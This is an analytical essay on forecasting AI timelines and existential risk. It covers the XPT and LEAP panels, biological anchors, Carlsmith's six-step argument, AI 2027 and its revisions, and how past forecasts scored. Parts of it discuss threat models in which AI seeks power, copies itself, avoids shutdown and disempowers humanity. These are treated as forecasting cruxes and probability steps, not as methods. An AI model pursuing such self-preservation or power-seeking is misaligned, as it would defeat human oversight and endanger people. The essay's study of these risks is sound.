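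Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics had little influence even on the concerned group's small change. Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

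The disagreement doesn't seem to come from poor understanding. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The concerned group spent far fewer hours on the project than the sceptics, but its members already worked in the field.

### What would change their minds?

The institute asked participants to look for cruxes, questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. In an invented example of how a crux can narrow a disagreement, a worried forecaster puts the risk at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. Their crux is whether evaluators will find certain dangerous abilities in AI systems by 2030.

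| | Chance that evaluators find them | Risk if they do | Risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 60% | 30% | 17.5% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 4% | 0.67% |

If the forecasters are consistent, each expects their estimate after the evaluation to equal their current one on average. For the worried forecaster, 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 17.5% = 25%. But the two disagree about what the evaluators will find, so the result will surprise one of them more than the other. If the evaluators find nothing, the gap shrinks from 24 percentage points to about 17. If they find the abilities, it grows to 26 points, even though the sceptic's estimate quadruples. An observer who thought the evaluators had a 35% chance of finding the abilities would expect the gap to fall to 20 points on average.

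The institute's best real crux resembled this one but would close much less of the gap. It was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 points to 21.5 on average.

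A single question was unlikely to narrow the disagreement much more. As the institute points out, if two people knew of one question that would largely settle their dispute, they would probably disagree less already. Several cruxes together could narrow it further, but the institute didn't know how closely their answers were related. For example, if AI systems that avoid shutdown also tend to seek power in other ways, discovering the second behavior would add less than discovering the first.

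The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group found questions about progress in aligning AI with human intentions most informative. The sceptics distrusted arguments with several theoretical steps, and cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Economic growth from AI and many of the usual measures of its abilities were weak cruxes, so even very fast progress on them may do little to resolve the disagreement about extinction.

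Participants agreed about some larger matters, including the chance of powerful AI by 2100. They defined this as AI that outperforms humans at the cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics' median chance was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. The groups differed far more about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world, with a median year of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

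The sceptics gave a 30% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human wellbeing very low. The concerned group gave 40%, so much of the dispute seems to be about speed. If the sceptics' 30% were spread at a constant rate over the thousand years, a little over 2 percentage points would fall before 2100. That is still well above their 0.12% forecast for that period, partly because the thousand-year question included milder outcomes. The agreement may also be less solid than it looks, because nobody has much basis for forecasting the year 3000.

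Forecasters disagree less about what to do than their probabilities suggest. Some of the sceptics regarded a 1% chance of catastrophe as alarmingly high. Hadshar reports that XPT participants divided an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among several risks, and that both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of each. The two groups might give similar advice on whether to fund work on AI risk, but they would give very different advice on how much economic growth to give up for safety.

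### AGI forecasts in 2026

Superforecasters no longer expect AGI later than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the eighth wave of LEAP, its repeated survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, using the definition based on outperforming a 90th-percentile professional at non-physical work. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

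News reports can easily leave out the assumption that AGI arrives this century. An expert who gave the median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 50% = 40%, not 50%. The experts' median also gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065, under the same assumption. Interpolating between those years, the overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057.

In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed, while five AI experts gave 46%. Three and a half years of progress in AI must explain some of the change, but LEAP's definition also leaves out physical work. The institute also invited different experts to LEAP, many of whom may never have shown any interest in extinction, and this may be part of why the gap between experts and superforecasters closed.

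LEAP provides better evidence on whether opinions have changed, because some of the same people answered the same question twice. They forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups therefore fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months, with no organised debate between them. New evidence about AI may have brought the groups closer together, which four months of argument in the XPT failed to do, although LEAP's question was about impact rather than extinction.

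The superforecasters do not seem to have become more worried about AI as they became more impressed by it. In the same wave, about 70% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts. This fits the earlier comparisons, where forecasters disagreed more about the consequences of advanced AI than about its arrival.

The forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. That is 19 years earlier than the LEAP superforecasters' date, even though superhuman AI usually means AI that surpasses even the best people, which should take longer to reach than LEAP's 90th-percentile professional. LEAP's question is stricter in other ways, since it limits the cost and covers every mainly non-physical occupation, but those conditions would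 have to cause a very long delay to explain the gap. Sentinel also had six more months of news, but that can't explain much of the gap because its previous date was already 16 years earlier than the superforecasters'.

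## What does a deeply researched AI forecast add, and where can it go wrong?

Researchers who spend months on one forecast usually publish their assumptions and the arithmetic that connects them, so other people can find the weak assumptions. A panel's median date comes with no such calculation. The panel's members may all have good reasons, but nobody can tell from the median which assumption would have to be wrong for the date to move by ten years.

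### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra circulated a draft report that forecast TAI using "biological anchors". Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the method treats computation as the main bottleneck on AI progress. This turns the question of when TAI will arrive into one of how much computation it requires. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, took about 10²³ FLOP.

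Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system. Nobody knew, so she used comparisons with biology as anchors. One anchor is the computation a human brain performs, and another is the computation performed by all animal brains throughout evolution. The estimate also depends on how far ahead the system has to plan, from seconds to years. Cotra gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and left 10% for the possibility that they were all far too low.

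She then estimated how fast the available computation would grow. Companies can spend more on it, its price can fall, and better algorithms can get more out of each FLOP. Multiplying the yearly growth in all three gives the growth in "effective compute", and the date follows from a division:

years until TAI = log(computation needed ÷ computation available now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

A simplified example that starts from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 shows how the date depends on each input. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the growth factor of 3.6 to Cotra's forecast, and the factor of 10.7 comes from later data.

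| Computation needed | Growth of 3.6 times a year | Growth of 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP | 2038 | 2030 |
| 10³⁵ FLOP | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10³⁷ FLOP | 2045 | 2034 |

If TAI needs 100 times as much computation, it arrives two to four years later, while the higher growth rate brings it forward by eight to twelve years. Cotra's own median was about 2050, and it came from a more complicated model that covered a wide range of requirements.

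Algorithmic progress mattered more to the result than the anchors, which many critics attacked. Some of the anchors do look strange, but Astral Codex Ten reports that dropping all of them except the most plausible, a human brain that plans over hours or days, barely changes the result. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the figure in the later data was 200%. Correcting that number raises the growth factor from 3.6 to about 8.3 and moves the date in the middle row of the example from 2042 to 2033.

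Cotra had written that she spent less time on this than on any of her model's other three main components. Her main source was a paper by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra then assumed slower progress for TAI, because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. This adjustment explains a little under a third of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from relying on image classification, an easy task where researchers had already found many of the improvements. Algorithms improved much faster on harder tasks.

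The blogger nostalgebraist complained early on that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. Months of research only help if they go into the inputs that strongly affect the forecast, and a forecaster can find those in an afternoon by doubling and halving each input. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research also criticised Cotra for entering some of the main growth rates as single values instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as many forecasters now expect.

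Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the specific criticisms but defends the method as a way to set limits on the date. The evolutionary anchor seems a reasonable upper limit on the computation needed, but it gives a reasonable limit on the date only if the assumed growth rate is about right.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's report divides the path to an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six steps, and each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The last column shows the answers of an imaginary reader who gives every step a slightly higher probability than Carlsmith does.

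| Step | Carlsmith | More worried reader |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI that plans strategically and has advanced abilities becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 90% |
| Versions that don't seek power are much harder to build than attractive versions that do | 40% | 50% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% |
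| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of almost all humanity | 40% | 50% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **12.7%** |

Nobody could show that 50% is a less reasonable answer than 40% to whether safe systems will be much harder to build, but differences this small across all the steps give the more worried reader two and a half times the risk. A calmer reader who lowers the first five answers by ten points and the last by five gets 1.7%, so small differences of judgement produce a more than sevenfold range. The same change has more effect on steps with low probabilities. Adding ten points to a 40% step raises the total by a quarter, compared with an eighth for the 80% step. Carlsmith later increased the overall estimate to more than 10%.

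Dividing an outcome into many steps can also make it look less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One cause is that people are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%. If each of six steps has a true probability of 95%, the outcome has a probability of 74%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each step 85% will get 38%.

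People also tend to forget how much they would learn if the earlier steps happened. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of three steps towards catastrophe has an 80% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Without knowing which is true, we would give each step a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The correct probability of all three steps is the average of 51.2% and 0.8%, which is 26%. Someone who saw the first step happen would suspect that AI was hard to control, and should raise the probability of the second step to 68%. Carlsmith asks for conditional probabilities like this, but giving them takes discipline.

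A list of steps also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, so Carlsmith's 5% isn't an estimate of all existential risk from AI. Good Judgment's superforecasters may have shown the downward bias, since their direct estimate was about five times the one implied by their answers to the six steps. However, the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products, which could explain some of the gap.

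The bias doesn't always favour safety, because splitting an outcome into steps lowers its estimated probability, whichever outcome the author splits. A report could list six things that must all go right for humanity to keep control of AI. A forecaster who gave each an 80% chance would get a 26% chance of keeping control and a 74% chance of losing it. Leaving a story whole has its own bias, because people often judge a vivid, detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts, even though it can't be. An author could estimate the risk directly, then through steps to catastrophe, then through steps to safety, and investigate any large gap between the three estimates.

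### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a research group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, tries to forecast when AI will take over improving AI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, along with the forecasting models behind it. The models predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do a leading company's programming much faster and more cheaply than its staff.

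The simpler model extrapolates time horizons measured by METR, which tests AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. The model starts from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Two forecasters chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work and Lifland chose 10 years. Each gave roughly equal weight to two growth patterns, one in which every doubling takes 4.5 months and one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

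The choice between the two patterns matters more than the choice of threshold. These are the waiting times before any allowance for AI speeding up its own development, counting a month of work as 167 hours:

| Horizon needed | Doublings | If doublings take equal time | If each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
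| Any length | Any number | No limit | Always under 45 months |

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total wait can never exceed 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, whatever a superhuman coder has to be able to do. A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal pointed this out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The starting horizon also has little effect on the most likely date. When a Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the single most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035. The modellers had treated the 10% as certain and given little reason for choosing it.

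titotal also found that another curve with three adjustable numbers fitted METR's data just as well. By 2030, one curve implied an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. METR had only 11 data points, too few to choose between them. To make the same point more broadly, titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible story for trusting some of the data and ignoring the rest. They put superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year away to never.

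Other criticisms were about differences between the published explanation and the code. The group's preferred model appeared to start by fitting a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the forecasters had set the relevant date themselves. A widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model. titotal concluded that people should not base life decisions on work of this standard, and should prefer plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

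Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, dropped one of their arguments for shrinking doubling times, and agreed that the graph was unrepresentative and the write-up unclear in places. But they disagreed that a model should leave out important factors just because nobody has measured them. For example, AI research will probably speed up as AI does more of it, and a forecaster who omits this for lack of data is assuming no speed-up. They considered their model the least bad available and still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. At first they doubted that the criticisms would change their median much, but Lifland later edited the reply to say they plausibly would.

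*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. That seems fair for details such as the exact starting horizon, but not for the shape of the curve. With 11 data points to constrain the choice, a modeller who can choose whether doubling times stay equal or shrink can get almost any date in the next ten years. The model mostly shows what follows from its authors' intuitions about how AI progress accelerates. That is useful, but it is much weaker evidence for 2027 than a trend that led there without those intuitions.

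### Five forecasts in 19 months

The group has revised its forecasts several times. An "automated coder" is an AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire programming staff. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a harder milestone, reached when a company would do better with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

| Published | Median forecast | Main reason for the change |
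|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo: intelligence explosion in 2028. Lifland: superhuman coder in 2030 | |
| December 2025 | Automated coder. Kokotajlo: late 2029. Lifland: mid-2032 | Corrections to the model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder. Kokotajlo: mid-2028. Lifland: earlier by a similar amount | New evidence of AI progress |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo: end of 2028 | New inputs, with little overall effect |
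| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher. All authors: probably 2027 | METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic |

Even the first forecast was later than the scenario's title suggests. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year and changing it would have been annoying.

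The December model has three stages. It first predicts when AI will automate coding, using METR's time horizons together with forecasts of computing power and staff. It then predicts how fast AI will acquire "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Finally, it simulates how quickly fully automated research would improve AI. That speed depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

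AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains why the dates became later. With Lifland's median inputs and each doubling taking less time than the last, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from estimating that AI would speed up research less before that milestone. The old model ignored diminishing returns to research and had a bug that exaggerated the early speed-up. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and updated inputs each added about a year. The group says better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

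The authors then adjusted the results by judgement. For the automated coder, Lifland moved the new model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. Kokotajlo intuitively expected an earlier date than the model gave, but he mostly went with the model. He listed in advance what would change his mind, and said that continued fast progress on benchmarks would make his forecast earlier. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made his median more than a year earlier.

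In August, the group added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three methods, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, so they could easily share an error.

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All of these authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027,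 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

One of the new estimates keeps the old model but discards every simulated future that doesn't match the speed-up of 1.7, which gives a median date of February 2027. With Kokotajlo's inputs, this removes more than 96% of the simulations and relies on the extreme edge of a model that had just failed for reasons the authors have not settled. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, so the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the old model, though several of them use measurements or staff surveys from one company, Anthropic.

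### Responsive or fragile?

The best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project changed their forecasts often, but by small amounts. In December 2025, Lifland's median date for an automated coder was mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027. Eleven months later, Lifland expected a harder milestone in 2027. The median had moved at least four and a half years earlier, to about the date that Lifland had previously given a 10% chance.

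The November revision took account of an important measurement that did not exist in August, and a forecaster who ignored that measurement would deserve less trust. The December revision mostly corrected mistakes, which suggests that the original model was fragile. The corrections were sensible, but they moved the forecast away from the date its authors favoured a year later. If that later date is right, the flawed model was more accurate than the corrected one, presumably because some of its errors cancelled out. Fixing a model's known mistakes therefore doesn't guarantee a more accurate date.

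November's update may also be too large. METR's plausible range for the acceleration was 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is a factor of 1.2 to 2.4. At the lower end, there would be much less reason to abandon the August forecast.

The size of a forecaster's revisions can show whether they revise too much. If a consistent forecaster gives an event a probability p, the squares of all later changes in that probability, including the final jump to 0 or 1 when the question resolves, should add up to p(1 − p) on average. For a forecast of 30%, that is 0.21. Moving from 30% to 10% and then to 60% already adds up to 0.29. One such case could be bad luck, but a forecaster who exceeds the expected total on question after question is overreacting. The AI Futures Project publishes full distributions, so somebody could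 eventually run this test on its work, though it would be easier if the group kept forecasting the same milestone.

### What the extra months buy

When a forecast's assumptions are published, other people can revise it without starting again. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's method to include AI speeding up its own development, and got a median of 2043. When John Crox put newer data into Davidson's model in 2025, the date moved to 2030. A crowd's median can't be revised this way, because nobody knows which of its members' assumptions are out of date. Publishing the code also lets readers test their doubts. *The practical value of flawed models* questions the shrinking doubling times in *AI 2027*, so it sets their probability to about zero and runs the simulation again.

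The best-known forecasts come from a small circle. Cotra was working at Open Philanthropy at the time of her AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), and Carlsmith worked there too. Lifland co-founded Samotsvety, reviewed Carlsmith's report and is a lead author of the AI Futures forecasts. Scott Alexander wrote the *AI 2027* story and, on Astral Codex Ten, the assessment of Cotra's report. They disagree often and in public, but three forecasts from this circle still contain less independent information than three from people who had never met.

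Detailed models also have the same selection problem as expert panels. Kokotajlo thinks such models only make sense for someone who has already concluded from simpler arguments that AGI could well arrive within a decade, so the published ones probably lean towards early dates. The AI Futures Project campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, and an early date strengthens its case. This gives outsiders another reason to want the inputs checked by someone with no stake in the answer. It doesn't make the date wrong, and Cotra, who is just as concerned about AI, made a forecast that now looks too late.

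A funder with 1,000 hours could therefore improve on two ordinary 500-hour studies by reserving 100 hours of each for a critic who expects a different answer and has access to the code before publication. Working in their spare time, titotal found a series of problems in *AI 2027* that its reviewers had missed or let through. The two authors could also choose their models before seeing each other's, so that the difference between their dates gives some idea of how much depends on the choice of model.

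## Which forecasts of AI progress have proved accurate so far?

Some AI forecasts by panels, crowds and individual researchers can already be scored because their dates have passed, unlike forecasts for 2050. Since 2022 these forecasters have mostly underestimated progress, and a panel that had months to think about its answers made some of the largest errors.

### The XPT's first 38 outcomes

Three of the AI questions in the 2022 tournament concerned the scores that language models would reach on standard tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. A fourth question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group had assigned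 to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

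Over all 38 resolved questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The other questions covered subjects such as bioweapons, nuclear weapons and green technology. Experts did worse than superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000.

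In both fields, the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did. AI exceeded both groups' expectations, while green technology fell short of them. The AI experts' greater accuracy on the four benchmarks may be due more to enthusiasm for their field than to better knowledge of it, although two fields are too few to tell.

The typical participant also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Many of the 38 questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and predicting more of the same works very well on those. "No change" was a terrible forecast for AI benchmarks, where progress surprised nearly everyone, but there were fewer of these surprises.

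The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, which would put it near the 84th percentile if accuracy followed a normal curve. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. Averaging cancelled out individual errors but not shared ones, such as being too cautious about AI and too optimistic about hydrogen. Extending a trend avoids some of those errors because nobody has to judge whether progress is about to slow down. But some questions still need judgement because there is no trend to extend, as with the Olympiad in 2022, when no AI had won a medal of any kind.

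### Cotra's inputs against the panel's

Three XPT questions resembled inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model, and they provide the closest thing to a direct comparison between a deep study and a panel. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's figures with the median forecasts of the 31 or 32 superforecasters who answered each question, and with estimates that Epoch AI had published by 2023.

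| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2024 | Already above both by 2023 |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | Above $35 million but under $100 million by 2023 |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 0.75 years |

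Cotra was closer on computation per dollar, but her figure in the table is a revision from August 2022, made while the XPT was running. In her 2020 report she had used about 4 × 10¹⁷, which was lower than the panel's forecast and less accurate. The revision allowed for a chip two to three times as powerful, for bulk discounts that cut the price by a similar factor, and for companies using about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. Together these corrections raised the figure almost tenfold. The discounts explain much of Cotra's advantage over the panel, because the XPT question was about the retail price.

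The panel's forecast of training costs for the end of 2024 was clearly too low. It was out of date by 2023, even though the panel made it more than a year after Cotra made hers, and for an earlier date. The top of the panel's 90% range was only $70 million. Cotra's forecast may have been too high, and in 2022 she lowered her odds of a $1 billion training run by 2025. On a logarithmic scale, her forecast would be closer than the panel's if the record training cost passed about $187 million.

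Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years between 2025 and 2040, which is about 41% growth a year. The panel's medians for 2024 and 2050 imply a doubling every 8.4 years, or less than 9% growth a year. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would cost less than $60 million. Astral Codex Ten compared Cotra's growth rates with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and found her close on both spending and the price of computation.

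The forecasters' methods probably explain part of this. Cotra worked backwards from what a company would pay for a transformative system. Many XPT forecasters estimated the current cost and multiplied it by a modest factor. Some used chip price data so old that they predicted future prices higher than what buyers were already paying, a mistake that another hour of research would have fixed.

However, the panel forecast algorithmic progress more accurately than Cotra did. Its forecast corresponds to efficiency gains of 54% a year, compared with 22% to 41% for Cotra's range. Epoch AI estimates the actual gains at about 150% a year. The panel's question was easier because it covered only image classification. Cotra had also spent little time on algorithms.

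Putting the panel's three medians into Cotra's model moves its median date for TAI from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because the panel forecast slow growth in spending. Few forecasters would now defend 2090. On this evidence the deep study did better than the panel overall, but its only clear advantage was on spending. Its advantage on prices depends on the revision, and it did worse on algorithms.

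### Metaculus before ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT existed, Charles Dillon studied Metaculus's AI questions in *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* and found weak evidence that the site's users expected too much of AI rather than too little. He used the Community Prediction from the same early point as in his study of crowd size.

On 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen by a given date, the forecasts implied that about 17.5 would happen, and 11 did. A result that low would have had a 2.5% chance if the questions were independent. The true chance was higher, because a slow year for AI affects many of the questions at once. The Brier score was 0.203, modestly better than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% to every question. Half of the questions lasted less than 77 days, so even short-range forecasts about AI were hard.

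Forecasts on the numerical questions were less accurate. For each question, forecasters gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but only 2 of the 16 ranges did. If the ranges were well calibrated and the questions independent, so few would contain the answer only about once in 500 times. The errors had no consistent direction, with eight results implying faster or less safe progress than predicted and eight implying the opposite. Some errors had little to do with AI research. One forecast was wrong because a boom in bitcoin mining raised the price of graphics chips. On another question, scores barely improved, apparently because nobody had tried to improve them.

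Dillon also looked at questions that ask when something will happen. Six of the seven that had resolved did so earlier than predicted, but this is weak evidence that forecasters expected too little progress, because questions about developments that were running late hadn't resolved yet. Dillon therefore counted all 41 date questions, including the unresolved ones. Forecasters had given five developments at least a 75% chance of having happened by the time of the count, and only two had.

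Metaculus replied with a larger review, *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record*, which covers 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones. It finds that the site's AI forecasts robustly beat naive baselines. Open Philanthropy adds that the AI forecasts were less accurate than the site's forecasts on other subjects. They therefore deserved less trust than the site's overall record would suggest.

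### A survey of people who follow AI closely

AI Digest, a website about AI developments, asked its readers around the start of 2025 to forecast the year ahead. Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyse the 421 responses. Most respondents were young professionals who took fast progress seriously. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

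| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
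| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

This is a much better record on benchmarks than the XPT's, partly because the respondents were looking one year ahead instead of two or three and had seen a lot of progress since 2022. They were also lucky with timing, as much of their apparent accuracy on FrontierMath came from OpenAI's announcement of o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before that announcement and about 10% too high afterwards.

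Epoch AI found reasons for some of the missed forecasts in the forecasters' written rationales. On Cybench, forecasters often just remarked that the test looked hard instead of extending the existing trend, and they expected companies to avoid reporting scores that would make a model look dangerous. On SWE-bench, they expected scores to keep climbing almost to the maximum, but progress slowed earlier.

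Extending the recent trend would also have produced too low a forecast for revenue. Many respondents assumed that revenue would grow two to three times a year, and the starting figure was several months old. Tripling the corrected figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, but revenue actually grew by a factor of 4.8. Even people who were more optimistic about AI than nearly anyone else underestimated how much customers would pay for it. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

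Three other questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in cybersecurity, in models acting on their own, and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The median forecasts were 60%, 65% and 30%, respectively. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the medians' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give much help to someone with only basic training in biology.

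Some respondents also gave ranges they thought were 80% likely to contain the answer. The ranges contained it 70% to 87% of the time on the five benchmarks but only 58% of the time on revenue. These forecasters knew roughly how uncertain they were about test scores but were overconfident about revenue, and forecasting TAI requires judging both AI capabilities and their economic effects.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, at least on FrontierMath. They were slightly less accurate overall on the research-related benchmarks, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Ajeya Cotra finished third of the 421 forecasters. One person's good result in one year is weak evidence about the value of long study, but it doesn't suggest that spending months on a model makes someone worse at quick forecasts.

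In January, the AI Futures Project invited forecasts for 2026 on benchmark scores, revenue, AI's effect on research productivity, and public opinion. The questions cover the whole year, so the final results will come after it ends.

### LEAP and the events of 2026

Some advances have already come sooner than the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, thought likely. One question was about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems, one of which people had already solved. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve another by 2040, and about a 20% chance that it would do so by 2030. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking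 proofs, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

If the experts' 20% is spread evenly over the years to 2030, only 4 or 5 percentage points fall before that date. The proof was a surprise by that measure, but one surprise can't show that the 20% was unreasonable, because events with a one-in-five chance should happen a fifth of the time. It is stronger evidence about the extreme forecasts. A quarter of the experts had given more than 81% for 2040 and another quarter less than 30%, so the first group's forecasts now look at least 2.7 times as good as the second's on this question.

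The panel also gave an average probability of 28% to a scenario in which AI in 2030 is little better than in 2025. That scenario is hard to reconcile with what AI can already do.

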